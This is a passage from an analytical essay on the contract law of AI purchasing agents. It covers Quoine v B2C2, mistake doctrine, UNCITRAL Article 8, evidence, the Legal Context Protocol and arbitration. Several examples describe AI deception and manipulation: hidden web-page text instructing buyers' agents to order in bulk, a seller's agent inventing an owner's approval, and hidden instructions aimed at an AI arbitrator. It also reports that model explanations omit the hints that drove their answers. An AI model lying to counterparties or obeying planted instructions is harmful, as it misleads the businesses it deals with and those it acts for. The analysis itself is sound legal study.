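Under the traditional English rule, a reply with different terms is a counter-offer, which the other side can accept by going ahead with the deal. The last terms sent before delivery therefore tend to govern. In *Butler Machine Tool v Ex-Cell-O* (1979), a seller lost its right to raise the price because it had signed and returned a slip accepting the buyer's terms. In most American states, such a reply usually still counts as an acceptance in a sale of goods, but the conflicting terms cancel each other out and general sales law fills the gap. That law lets a buyer recover losses that the seller had reason to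 foresee.

| Law and sequence of messages | Whose terms on liability apply | Most the brewery can recover |
|---|---|---|
| English law, if the manufacturer's confirmation comes last | The manufacturer's, if the court finds the limit reasonable | $5,000 |
| English law, if the brewery's agent replies with its own terms before the valves ship | The brewery's | $60,000 |
| Law of most US states, in either sequence | Neither side's | $60,000, if the loss was foreseeable |

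Existing law therefore gives an answer, which supports Zhai's general conclusion. But the English answer is not very sensible. The $55,000 difference depends on which program sent the last message, so both companies have a reason to instruct their agents always to answer the other side's terms. People have long done this on paper, but two agents could do it much faster, exchanging thousands of messages until one of the companies shipped the goods.

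A new statute on AI contracts wouldn't necessarily help. The UNCITRAL Model Law would confirm that the brewery has a contract with the manufacturer, but it has no rule for choosing between their terms. More directly, the two companies could sign a framework agreement before their agents trade, settling which terms prevail. Companies that meet only once, through their agents, could rely on the rules of a marketplace that both have joined. These options are a reason to favour McCormack and Hoffman's approach over waiting for courts, even if no legislature needs to act.

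The case for new arrangements is stronger if the agents negotiate instead of exchanging forms. The manufacturer's agent might offer a 3% discount in return for the liability limit, and the brewery's agent might accept. McCormack and Hoffman point out that a court could then have no standard way to decide which of the published terms, the negotiated changes, each agent's logs and the platform's settings make up the contract. If the published terms require arbitration, it may also be unclear whether the requirement covers a dispute about the discount. Patel recommends that businesses choose in advance which event counts as acceptance, and save a timestamped copy of the terms in force at that moment.

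Patel also thinks that agents could make standard terms harder to enforce. American courts can refuse to enforce a contract that is unconscionable, meaning roughly that one side obtained very unfair terms in an unfair way. Online sellers usually answer that the customer could have read the terms before clicking. That answer is less convincing if only the customer's agent visited the checkout page. For example, a household agent ordering a replacement filter might accept terms that turn the purchase into a subscription. Courts would still be reluctant to reject standard terms wholesale, because the terms are no harsher than before.

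Even a single agreed document may not settle what the parties have to do. Hoffman, in *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents*, separates whether a company is bound from what it is bound to. His example is *Raffles v Wichelhaus*, an 1864 English case about a sale of cotton due to arrive on a ship called the *Peerless*. Two ships of that name were sailing from Bombay, one in October and the other in December. The buyer and seller each meant a different ship, and the buyer did not have to take the cotton.

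Law teachers usually treat the case as an oddity. Hoffman suspects such misunderstandings could become common between AI agents that have never dealt with each other, because a judge would have no earlier dealings to help interpret their words. The startup and the data provider, for example, could disagree over whether "twelve months" meant a finished file or an ongoing feed. A judge would first look at the rest of the messages and at how data companies normally use the phrase. If neither reading was more reasonable, the court might decide that the agents had never made a contract.

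## What happens when an agent agrees to something its principal did not expect?

A principal usually has to honour a deal its agent unexpectedly made, unless the other side knew or should have known that something had gone wrong. The rules on attribution treat the agent's agreement as the principal's own. To get out of it, the principal normally has to show a mistake of a kind the law recognises, and surprise alone is not enough. Judges developed the law of mistake by asking what people knew when they made a contract. That question is hard to answer when two programs made the contract without a person involved.

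### The trades in Quoine v B2C2

The leading case is *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and did about 98% of the market-making on it, posting offers so that other users always had someone to trade with. One of its programs set these offers using prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, which lost access to outside prices and stopped posting offers to trade ether for bitcoin. No warning appeared because the relevant alert was off.

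Over the next six days, other users' trades used up most of the remaining offers. The shortage distorted the exchange's calculations, making two customers who had borrowed ether from Quoine appear unable to repay. The system automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer.

That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software normally worked out its prices from the 20 best offers on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote the software, had realised there might be too few offers for this calculation, so he included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether. The market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market rate. One of the two customers owned only about 13.5 bitcoin, but the exchange's system had no check to stop it from selling some 3,000 on that customer's behalf.

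At 6.15 the next morning Boonen emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine cancelled the trades and took the bitcoin back from B2C2's account. B2C2 sued, relying on a term in Quoine's agreement that a filled order was "irreversible". Quoine argued that a risk statement on its website let it cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that users had not received enough notice for the statement to become part of the agreement.

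### What the programmer knew

Quoine's main defence was that the two customers had made a mistake, so their contracts with B2C2 were void or could be set aside. Singapore law has two versions of this defence. At common law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew it. In equity, a more flexible body of rules, a court can set the contract aside if the other party should have known of the mistake and also behaved unconscionably, for example by taking unfair advantage of it.

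The court rejected both versions by four to one. The majority held, first, that nobody had made a mistake about a term. Both sides' programs had worked as designed, and the customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would not break down. The majority took this distinction between terms and assumptions from *Smith v Hughes*, in which a buyer of oats wrongly thought they were old ones. The buyer could escape the contract only if the seller knew that the buyer thought the contract itself promised old oats, not just that the buyer thought the oats were old.

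The majority then considered what B2C2 had known, in case the mistake did count. Nobody at the firm knew about the trades until the morning. But its software was deterministic, so it always gave the same output for the same input, and the majority looked at the person who had chosen those outputs. They asked whether Boonen, when he set the fallback price, knew or should have known that only a mistaken party would ever accept it, and whether he was trying to take advantage of such a mistake. The court would also count anything he, or whoever was running the program, learned before the trades. A programmer who heard about the breakdown on 18 April and left the software running to profit from it would therefore have lost the case.

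Boonen did not know of the customers' mistake in advance. He had chosen the price mainly to keep the software running and protect his firm, had lowered it twice, and thought it unlikely that anyone would accept it. To know of the mistake, he would have had to foresee what the majority called "a perfect storm of events". He sent his email after the trades, so it made no difference.

Jonathan Mance, a retired judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He thought a court should ask what a reasonable trader would have concluded on learning of the trades and the state of the market. If the only possible explanation was a fundamental error, the court should be able to set the trades aside in equity. Boonen's email showed that he had reached that conclusion as soon as he saw the trades. Mance reasoned that people who use computers have not agreed to accept the results of an obvious malfunction.

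The majority considered it artificial to imagine a human review that never took place. The parties had chosen to trade through software without knowing what contracts would result, and had not bargained for a chance to check them. Mance's test gives the fairer result on these facts, but it makes the survival of a trade depend on how it looks later, when other people may already have relied on it. B2C2's software had resold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Mance answered that a court could refuse to cancel a trade if doing so would harm an innocent third party.

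B2C2 therefore won its claim for breach of contract, but it lost its claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust. Under a trust, the bitcoin would have belonged to B2C2 and would generally have been safe from Quoine's creditors if the exchange had failed. All five judges held that Quoine had never intended to create a trust, since its customer accounts resembled bank deposits and it had warned users that they might lose their assets if it went bankrupt. The trial judge had also refused to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin, because its price had risen so much since the trades, and had left damages for a later hearing.

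### Why the test doesn't suit a language model

Boonen wrote the number 10 into his program and could explain to a judge why he chose it. Nobody chooses the price in this way for a language-model agent. Suppose B2C2 had told one to keep offers on the market and make a profit, and it had asked for 10 bitcoin per ether when the other offers ran out. The engineers who trained the model would never have thought about the price of ether on a small exchange, and neither the company that built the trading product nor B2C2 would have chosen the price. A court might treat any of them as the programmer, but none of them would have considered who might accept that offer.

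Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik saw a related problem in the trial judge's decision, which had used much the same test. They pointed out on the Oxford Law Blogs (2019) that a firm that doesn't know about a contract can't know about the other side's mistake, so firms trading by algorithm might escape the rule altogether. They also thought it unrealistic to expect a programmer to know of future mistakes. The majority replied that the programmer need only have foreseen the type of mistake, not the particular one. That works if the programmer designed a response to that type of mistake, but a language model can produce an offer that exploits a type nobody at the firm has considered.

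The model's log might even contain a description of the mistake, such as "this exchange seems to be malfunctioning, so a very high offer may be accepted". If a human trader had written that, it would be strong evidence that the firm knew about the mistake. The sentence seems to count under the majority's test only if a person read it before the trade, which gives firms a reason not to read their logs. A court could treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but it would struggle to do so if the firm had simply let the agent trade overnight.

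Tan (2022), in *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, concludes that the judgment leaves a gap for non-deterministic AI, but uses that term only for systems that keep learning after deployment. A language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, usually stay fixed while people use it, so most language-model agents would count as deterministic under Tan's definition, as Boonen's program does. Yet these agents often choose words partly at random and can give different answers to the same question. Even if a model always gave the same answer, no person would have chosen that answer, and the majority's test depends on a person's choice.

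Dhanoa (2021), in *Making Mistakes with Machines*, objects to the focus on programmers for a different reason. A firm may buy its software off the shelf from someone who knows nothing of its plans. Dhanoa compares focusing on the programmer to interpreting a contract by asking what the lawyer who drafted it intended and ignoring the client, and argues that a court should also ask why the firm chose that software and what it wanted the software to do. The Court of Appeal partly allowed for this by including the knowledge of whoever runs the program. Including that knowledge made no difference to B2C2, because Boonen was both programmer and director.

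For a language-model agent, the principal's instructions are probably the nearest equivalent to Boonen's fallback price. Telling the agent to find sellers who have mispriced their goods and buy before they notice would show the necessary knowledge, but telling it to get the best price would not, even if the agent then did the same thing.

English law has not settled this. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded in July 2026 that English private law can generally deal with accidental harm from AI, but left open how liability works when agents carry out many steps on their own. The law firm Wiggin notes that the Law Commission's discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) also raises the difficulty of proving that anyone had the knowledge many legal claims require. UNCITRAL considered adding a general rule on state of mind to its Model Law, perhaps based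 on how people designed and deployed the system, but left the question to judges.

### A thousand chairs instead of ten

Article 8 of the Model Law is a narrower rule on unexpected actions. It prevents one party from relying on an action of the other party's automated system if two conditions hold. First, the party using the system could not reasonably have expected the action. Second, the party relying on the action knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the other party did not expect it. The drafters let states leave the article out because they thought that existing law was adequate and that a special rule might interfere with it. The parties can also agree on a different rule.

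Suppose a café needs 10 chairs at $40 each, but its agent orders 1,000. The bill is $40,000 instead of $400. The first condition depends on what the café could reasonably have expected, not on what it actually expected. Normally, a café has no reason to expect such an error. But if the agent had made the same error a month earlier and the café had kept using it unchanged, it would be hard to argue that the café could not reasonably have expected the second error. Article 8 would then not help the café, even if the supplier had noticed the error.

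Suppose the supplier furnished the café last year and knows that it has 40 seats, and the agents' messages include the phrase "a few chairs for the back room". A reasonable supplier would have realised that something was wrong, so the supplier can't hold the café to the order. If the supplier has already made the chairs, it bears the cost. Article 8 doesn't by itself turn the order into one for 10 chairs, so the café may have to order again.

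A wholesaler that has never dealt with the café, and sells chairs by the thousand to hotels every day, would see nothing odd in the order. Article 8 doesn't protect the café against this seller, and the contract stands. If the café cancels before delivery, it may owe only the wholesaler's lost profit. If that profit is $10 a chair, the café would owe $10,000 on an order that should have cost $400.

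The answer is less clear if the supplier also uses an agent and nobody on its staff saw the order. UNCITRAL's guide to the Model Law compares the supplier with a reasonable person in the same situation, but doesn't specify whether that person has read the messages between the agents. If the person hasn't read them, companies could avoid the rule by leaving their agents unattended. It would be more sensible to expect a supplier to know what its agent received, since it chose to let software handle its orders. On that reading, Article 8 is close to Mance's test and might have helped Quoine, although B2C2 could have replied that the parties had agreed otherwise by making trades irreversible.

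### Writing a definition into the contract

Companies that trade regularly can agree on their own terms without waiting for a legislature to act. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers terms that businesses can put in a framework agreement or a marketplace can put in its rules. The European Law Institute (ELI), a research body that drafts model rules, is developing them with UNCITRAL. The version of 28 May 2026 is a working draft that the institute has not approved.

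The draft defines an "unexpected outcome" in three ways. Suppose the café and its supplier have a framework agreement that allows orders of up to 2,000 chairs and lets each side set lower limits for its own agent. The café has set a limit of 20, which the supplier can't see. The café's agent then orders 1,000.

| Draft definition | What counts as unexpected | Is the order for 1,000 chairs unexpected? |
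|---|---|---|
| Option A | An action outside the parameters or purposes in the contract | No, because the contract allows up to 2,000 |
| Option B | An action that the parties could not reasonably expect, given the system and its purposes | Probably, for a café with 40 seats |
| Option C | An action that departs from the parameters or objectives the user set in accordance with the contract | Yes, because the café set a limit of 20 |

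Option A is the easiest to apply, since both sides can read the contract, but it doesn't protect the café from orders within the generous limit the café agreed to. Option B leaves more to argue about. Option C protects the café best, but the loss falls on a supplier that could not have known the order was wrong. None of the definitions requires the supplier to have had reason to notice the mistake, so a café could use Option C to escape a contract that Article 8 would leave in place.

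The parties also have to decide what happens after an unexpected outcome. Under one version of the draft, the outcome doesn't bind the party whose agent caused it. Another requires that party to object promptly, after which the two sides review the action together. A third requires prompt notice and lets the party accept the outcome if it prefers. This would be risky for suppliers, because the café could keep the chairs and resell them if their price rose the next day, or reject them if it fell. Having to act promptly limits this advantage but doesn't remove it. Under a fourth version, a party that doesn't give prompt notice has to honour the deal.

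### Typing errors and agents' errors

American law gives more protection to a person who makes a slip herself than to one whose agent makes it. Suppose the café's owner accidentally types 1,000 when ordering chairs from a supplier's automated website. Under section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, she can cancel if the site gave her no opportunity to correct the error. She must also notify the supplier promptly, return the chairs as instructed, and not have benefited from them. The supplier can't exclude this right by contract, but it can prevent such cancellations by adding a confirmation screen that lets her correct the order.

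That protection covers only an individual's own error. If the owner's agent orders 1,000 chairs, the Act's official comments treat this as a system error and generally leave it to the law of mistake. An exception applies if the two sides have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors, such as having both systems check any order above 100 chairs against the café's usual quantities. The café could then cancel the order if its system ran the check and the supplier's did not, provided the supplier's check would have caught the error.

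As Dhanoa sets it out from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the general American rule on mistake is wider than Singapore's. It covers mistakes about a basic assumption behind the contract, such as that an exchange is working, not just mistakes about a term. A party can cancel if its mistake seriously upset the bargain and the other side had reason to know of the mistake or was at fault for causing it. The party can also cancel if enforcement would be unconscionable. In either case, it must not have taken on the risk of the mistake.

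Dhanoa thinks Quoine had taken that risk. The trial judge listed five missing safeguards: an alert when the pricing program failed, a halt to trading when offers ran out, a block on abnormal prices, a price range for forced sales, and a check that customers owned what the system was selling. Dhanoa would expect a company to take only the precautions usual in its business, not to guard against every possible failure. A café that gave its agent no spending limit would probably do badly under this test.

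### When the other side's agent caused the mistake

An agent may also make a mistake because the other side misled it. Suppose the supplier's agent falsely tells the café's agent that the café's owner has just approved 1,000 chairs by phone. Or suppose the supplier's web page contains text, hidden from people but readable by software, that instructs purchasing agents to order in lots of 1,000.

There is a case for holding the café to such an order, because it chose the agent and can test it, replace it or cap its spending. If buyers could cancel by claiming manipulation, some would claim it whenever they regretted a purchase. Manipulation is also hard to tell apart from ordinary sales tactics. A supplier's agent might warn that prices will rise next week, and human buyers often have to cope with such pressure.

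*Smith v Hughes* lets a seller stay silent while the buyer deceives himself, but the judges made an exception for fraud and deceit. English and American courts can usually cancel a contract that someone made because of a false statement about an important fact, even if the speaker honestly believed it. If messages from the supplier's agent count as the supplier's own, the café should therefore be able to cancel because of the lie about the phone call, whether or not anyone at the supplier knew about it. The rule fits hidden text less well when the text is an instruction rather than a statement of fact. However, the café never agreed to let its supplier instruct its agent, and a human buyer would not have seen the text.

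The supplier's position under the law of mistake depends on who thought of the trick. If its staff wrote the hidden text to exploit buyers' agents, they had the knowledge that the majority in *Quoine* required. If they only told their agent to sell as many chairs as possible, and the agent invented the phone call, no person had that knowledge, and the sale might stand under the majority's test. The American rule fits better because it also applies when the other party's fault caused the mistake. A court would still have to decide whether using such an agent without adequate checks was a fault.

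The choice of rule also affects who takes precautions. Suppose, with invented figures, that misleading messages from a seller's agent cost buyers an average of $20 per purchase. A buyer could screen them out for $30, while the seller could stop its agent from sending them for $1. If the law holds buyers to these deals, neither side takes precautions, because screening costs more than it saves and the seller profits from the deception. If buyers can cancel, the seller has a reason to spend the $1. But some buyers will never discover the deception, so the right to cancel may not deter the seller unless it also has to pay compensation.

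Other precautions are easier for the buyer to take. Reid and colleagues describe a company that authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, then realises during several days of negotiation that it meant $10,000. It lowers the limit in its own system, but the agent checked the limit only at the start and agrees to a price above the new one. Nobody misled the agent, and the seller had no way of knowing about the change, so there is little reason to make the seller bear the loss. Reid and colleagues suggest that the agent could ask for confirmation before the final commitment, or that the marketplace could provide a cooling-off period. Confirmation takes the buyer some time, while a cooling-off period puts part of the risk on sellers, who can't rely on a sale until the period ends.

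Sometimes an outsider misleads the agent and neither party is to blame. A hacker might alter the café's stock records so that its agent orders 1,000 chairs. The majority in *Quoine* compared the exchange's breakdown to a falsehood told by a third party. Such a falsehood does not undo a contract with someone who neither knew of it nor took part in it. Mance thought courts should be able to help even after a hack, if any reasonable trader would have recognised the error. Article 8 also covers outside interference, but only if the counterparty had reason to notice. The supplier that knew the café had 40 seats would therefore lose the sale, while the wholesaler could keep it. This divides the risk reasonably, because the wholesaler could not have protected the café's records.

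## How could a breach be proved, and who would decide the dispute?

To rely on the rules on attribution and mistake, a party has to prove the facts. The café that received 1,000 chairs has to show what its supplier had reason to know. The startup that paid $2,000 for twelve months of price data and received seven has to show what the provider's agent agreed to sell. When people make a contract, they leave messages, drafts and witnesses, but two agents may leave only a record of the payment.

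The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which Bridget McCormack leads, lists four questions for such disputes in *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce*: who was ultimately behind the act, on whose behalf they acted, what the parties agreed, and what authority the agent had. A claimant also has to show what the other side did afterwards, which isn't on the list. The table applies these points to the startup's claim.

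| What the startup must show | How the provider might reply | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The provider stood behind the agent | The agent belonged to someone else | A registration or credential that links the agent to the company |
| The agent had authority to sell | It exceeded its limits, and the startup knew them | A signed record of the limits |
| The terms promised a file covering twelve months | The terms at the time promised a running feed | A copy of the terms that neither side could have altered |
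| The provider sent only seven months | It sent everything, and the startup lost part of the file | A signed receipt, or an independent check on delivery |

### Why logs and explanations may be weak evidence

In most civil cases, English and American courts require only that a fact be more likely than not, so the startup doesn't need perfect evidence. In *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?*, Rinehart (2025) doubts that data logs, model weights or a model's own explanations will meet legal standards of proof. This seems too pessimistic about logs, because courts routinely accept computer records, and since 2017 the US Federal Rules of Evidence have let a qualified person certify that a digital copy matches the original.

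The bigger problem is that a log of the messages may not include the agent's instructions, the web pages it read or the exact version of the model. Nobody can rerun the negotiation without these, and the model might choose different words the second time anyway. If the startup rents its agent, some of this material will be on the supplier's servers, and the supplier may not keep it for long.

Gaps in the records are more likely when several organisations take part. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026) examines a purchase that involves a buyer, a supplier and a compliance service. Suppose the compliance service's agent approves a shipment of 500 batteries, and the supplier's agent then changes the offer to 800. All three logs could be accurate without showing whether the approval covered the final order. A shared record could link each approval to a particular version of the offer, but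 in the paper's case confidentiality limits what that record can contain, because the companies may not want to show each other everything it would need.

A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weaker evidence than a log. When asked why it did something, a model writes new text, which may not describe how it reached the decision. In experiments, models have often changed an answer because of a hint and then explained the answer without mentioning the hint. Reasoning written before the model acted is more useful, but sometimes there isn't any, as with many of GPT-5.6 Sol's breaches in ContractSim.

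A claim for breach rarely depends on why the breach happened. A provider that promised twelve months of data and sent seven has broken the contract, whether its agent cheated or made an error. Reasons matter mainly when one side alleges deceit or argues that the other knew about a mistake.

### Recording the terms

On 24 June 2026 the AAA and Integra Ledger, a blockchain company, launched the Legal Context Protocol, an open standard for recording which terms governed a purchase. A seller adopts it by putting a small file at a fixed address on its website, and the file gives the location of the seller's legal terms. Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*, part of a pre-launch draft, requires nothing more and gives the setup time as five minutes.

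The more useful versions add a fingerprint, which programmers call a hash. A standard formula turns the document into a short string of characters. Changing "twelve" to "seven", or deleting a comma, produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different documents with the same one. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes how agents would use it. For the startup, the steps would be:

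1. The startup's agent finds the provider's file and downloads the terms.
2. The provider's offer quotes the fingerprint of the terms that will apply. The startup's agent computes the fingerprint of the document it downloaded, and stops if the two differ.
3. The agent checks the terms against the startup's own rules, such as which countries' law it will accept.
4. The agent pays. The payment record includes the fingerprint, and each side keeps a copy of the terms.
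5. If the two sides later disagree, either can compute the fingerprint of its copy and compare it with the one in the payment record.

A match shows that the copy is the document that applied to this payment. The provider can't pass off a later version as the original, and the startup doesn't have to rely on the provider's records.

Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix A* works through four levels of the standard, with a company's purchasing agent buying from an online service.

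| Level | What the agent buys | What the record adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A single use of the service, for up to $10 | The terms are at a known address, but the seller could change them the next day |
| 2 | A recurring plan, for up to $5,000 a month | The fingerprint shows which version applied |
| 3 | A commitment to spend $25,000 in a year | The buyer signs the fingerprint, with the date and time |
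| 4 | A purchase for which the buyer insists on a formal way to settle disputes | The terms name the arbitration rules, the place and a contact for complaints |

In the Level 3 example, the buyer lets its agent sign alone only for sums below $10,000, so an employee reads the terms and approves the commitment. The buyer's own policy stops the agent here, and the AAA says the protocol doesn't slow or block a deal. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026), however, describes the protocol itself as halting expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person signs off. If a buyer has no such policy, the protocol may give it strong evidence of a purchase without preventing one it regrets.

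The AAA acknowledges that the protocol "does not make an agreement enforceable". It proves which document applied, but a court can still find that the agent had no authority or that a clause is an unlawful penalty. The fingerprint also can't show what "twelve months" means or how much data the provider sent. Nobody can recreate the terms from the fingerprint, so somebody has to keep the document. According to Legal Context Protocol's *Reference Implementation*, Integra's version stores copies of public terms on a distributed network but leaves the parties to store private terms themselves.

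It is unclear how many sellers use the protocol. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (2026) names 17 founding contributors besides the AAA and Integra, including Google, IBM and the stablecoin issuer Circle. Their support doesn't show that sellers are using the protocol. Four Pillars, a crypto research firm that discloses it may have investments in the field, points out that nothing compels a seller to publish the file, and that the benefit comes only if there is a dispute, which is rare. OpenAI, Stripe and Coinbase, which have their own large commerce and payment protocols, are not founding contributors and could build similar features themselves.

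Four Pillars thinks the AAA could remove much of the doubt by showing that the record carries legal force in a real dispute. The AAA has recruited 37 lawyers to examine subjects including AI-based evidence and arbitration procedure, according to National Law Review's *AAA Launches AI Ambassador Program as Dispute Resolution Enters the Agentic Era*.

### Permission to spend

A record of the terms doesn't show whether the buyer's agent had permission to spend the money. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records this permission in digitally signed instructions called "mandates". Legal Context Protocol's *AP2* describes three kinds. A user who is present signs a cart mandate for the exact purchase, and the merchant also signs it to guarantee delivery and the refund conditions. A user who leaves the agent to shop alone signs an intent mandate, which sets limits such as a maximum price, the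 types of merchant and an expiry date. A payment mandate carries the authorisation through the payment network.

An intent mandate protects the user only on points the user thought to include. PYMNTS gives the example of a customer who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000. Suppose the agent books a non-refundable one for $2,900 and the customer falls ill. If the mandate mentioned only the price, it is evidence against the customer. It helps the customer only if it also required a refundable booking, which Davis Wright Tremaine lists among the conditions AP2 can record. Some retailers, including Target, already treat an agent's choices as the customer's own, which favours the retailer in a dispute.

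A breach can also be hard to prove if the merchant's website leaves out terms of the sale. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) notes that a dispute may depend on what the agent saw and accepted, and rates merchants on whether their published information makes clear points such as the total price, return terms and delivery date. If a website gave no deadline for returns, even a perfect record of the purchase can't show that the seller broke one.

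### Card payments and stablecoins

If the startup paid by card, it can claim that the data was not as described and ask its bank to reverse the payment, which is called a chargeback. The bank decides from documents, and the losing side can still sue.

American consumers have extra protection against payments they did not authorise. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, federal law typically limits their loss to $50 on a credit card and at most $500 on a debit card, and the card networks' own rules often reduce it to zero. The card issuer reimburses the customer, then can pass the loss through the merchant's bank to the merchant, unless the merchant proves that the customer authorised the payment. When an agent made the purchase and nobody kept good records, the merchant usually bears the loss, so merchants have a strong reason to ask for mandates. AP2 also has tables that allocate liability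 for particular problems, including an agent picking the wrong item.

Stablecoin payments have no comparable procedure. Once the network confirms the transfer, often in about a second, the buyer has no bank to ask for the money back. The startup can still sue the provider if it knows who the provider is. Fisher and McCormack (2026) write in *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* that someone who pays from a pure cryptocurrency wallet has "no recourse", because the payment doesn't lead back to any person, company or jurisdiction, but that is too strong for a startup that can identify the provider. However, the provider holds the money during the case and may have spent it by the end. A successful chargeback returns the money to the buyer, so the provider has to sue.

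Stablecoins are still attractive for small purchases. Legal Context Protocol's *The Problem* puts the fee on some networks at less than a tenth of a cent. A company that sells data for a few cents at a time could not afford ordinary card fees, so the cheapest purchases are likely to be paid for in stablecoins and therefore to be the hardest to reverse.

This could change if card companies bring their dispute rules to stablecoin payments. Stripe, Visa and Mastercard were working on a joint stablecoin platform in June 2026, according to *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) by the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which oversees a worldwide system of identity codes for companies.

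### Registering agents

A digital signature identifies a cryptographic key, which is not always enough to identify a defendant. Fisher and McCormack note that a blockchain can prove that a certain key signed a transaction, but not that the key belongs to a certain company's finance director. Fraudsters already profit from similar confusion with emails that appear to come from someone with authority in a business. The FBI recorded over $2.9 billion in American losses from such fraud in 2023.

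Several proposals would therefore tie every agent to a legal person, a human or organisation that can sue or be sued. *Law at the Speed of AI* set out the most elaborate of these, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in November 2026. A company would register its agent with an independent registry. The public entry would not name the company, but the full record would. Software attached to the agent would check each significant act against machine-readable versions of the company's contracts and policies, then allow it, block it or refer it to someone else. When the agent dealt with another company, it would present a signed credential showing what it could do, without revealing any internal documents.

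AULA also proposes comparing both sides' signed records, as described in the first section. A missing record would count as a discrepancy after a grace period, so neither side could avoid the comparison by withholding its record.

Short-lived sub-agents make identification harder. Suppose the provider's sales agent creates a sub-agent that agrees a price with the startup and then disappears. The startup may know only the name of a program that no longer exists. Under AULA, the sub-agent would have its own entry beneath the sales agent's. The provider would remain responsible for what the sub-agent did, so it could not get out of the contract by deleting the sub-agent.

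A sub-agent could never have more authority than the agent that created it, but this rule alone doesn't cap the sub-agents' combined authority. An agent with a $2,000 spending limit could create ten sub-agents with the same limit, which could spend $20,000 in total. AULA also provides for a mandate covering a whole group of agents, and the company would need to set an overall limit there.

GLEIF expects that companies will need to issue and cancel agents' credentials "on the fly", and warns that this may be difficult if an outside body has to approve each one. AULA would register every sub-agent before it first acted, so the registry would have to keep up with agents that can create others in seconds. GLEIF instead proposes an Agent Mandate Credential, which would build on the identity codes that companies already use in finance. Like the AAA, GLEIF has an interest in the answer, but it fairly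 points out that existing law can usually allocate liability once somebody proves who authorised what.

No registry can include everyone. Anybody can run a copy of an open-weight model on their own computer, and AULA could only have its members refuse to deal with it. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites reports that banks have already begun to block outside agents from customers' accounts because there is no agreed way to verify them. AULA would also be hard to get started, because membership is worth little until many other companies have joined. It is still unproven, as simulations comparing it with existing controls were still running when the paper came out.

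### Courts, arbitrators, platforms and AI

With its evidence in hand, the startup needs someone to decide the case. The choice usually involves giving up either speed or power.

| Who decides | Cost and speed | Power over the loser |
|---|---|---|
| A court | Often expensive, and can take years, though small-claims courts are cheaper | Can summon witnesses, freeze accounts and seize assets, mostly within its own country |
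| A human arbitrator | Often faster than a court, but the parties pay the arbitrator | Can order payment, but needs a court to enforce the order |
| A marketplace or card network | Cheap, and takes days to months | Can move money it controls and expel members |
| An AI arbitrator | Could cost cents and take minutes | Depends on the contract, and on a court if the loser refuses to pay |

Arbitration is most useful across borders. Four Pillars imagines a Korean company whose agent buys training data from a supplier in India, and half the files are corrupted. The company doesn't know whether Indian or Korean law applies, or where to complain. If it won a judgment at home, it might have to start again in an Indian court, because no treaty on court judgments has close to worldwide reach. The New York Convention of 1958 covers arbitration awards, and Legal Context Protocol's stewards cite it when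 they describe awards under the AAA's commercial rules as enforceable in over 170 countries.

Under the Convention, the winner must show the court a written arbitration agreement. The treaty's definition mentions signatures and an exchange of letters or telegrams, though many courts read it more broadly. The winner's case is weaker if an agent merely used a website whose terms mentioned arbitration than if it signed a fingerprint of those terms. A court can also refuse to enforce an award if the loser had no proper notice of the case. The loser could raise that objection if the notice went only to an agent and no person read it. A Level 4 record under the Legal Context Protocol helps with both problems because it includes a signed acceptance and a contact for disputes. Even with an enforceable award, the winner can't collect if the supplier has no assets in any of those countries.

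Reid and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on the arbitrators, the standards of evidence and a cancellation period for valuable deals. They warn that such procedures work only at human speed. An agent with a faulty setting could repeat the same bad purchase thousands of times before an arbitrator had read the first complaint.

AI could decide cases faster. *CyberJurors* (2026) observes that courts and customer service can't cope with the number of online shopping disputes. It uses a group of AI models as a jury to discuss the text and pictures that the buyer and seller take turns submitting. This is hard because the evidence arrives in fragments, over rounds of questions and rebuttals, and a model that reads it only once tends to miss details. The judge model in Wyse and colleagues' board game was highly accurate, but it only had to decide whether a short agreement about coloured squares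 covered a move.

The AAA introduced an AI arbitrator in late 2025 for construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone, with a human arbitrator reviewing the result. The review slows the process but makes the award easier to defend in court. French law, for example, requires the arbitrator in a domestic case to be human, and a court elsewhere might object to an award that no person had considered. A seller could also manipulate an AI arbitrator by hiding instructions in its evidence, just as it could manipulate purchasing agents by hiding instructions in its web pages.

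A fast decision is less useful if the loser ignores it. An AI arbitrator would be most effective in a marketplace that holds the seller's earnings, because the marketplace can pay the buyer at once. If the seller has nothing on deposit, the buyer would have to ask a court to enforce the decision, as with any other.

### A five-dollar dispute, 100,000 times

Suppose a company sells automated address checks for $5 each, and each check costs it $2.50 to run. If it skips 100,000 of the checks and returns made-up results, it saves $250,000.

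If one large retailer bought all the checks, the dispute is ordinary. The retailer has a claim for $500,000 and can afford a lawyer. It can prove most of the case with one copy of the terms, its payment records and a test of a random sample of the results.

If 100,000 different buyers each bought one check and lost $5, hardly any of them will sue. Judge Richard Posner observed that "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30". The table compares four routes, using invented figures.

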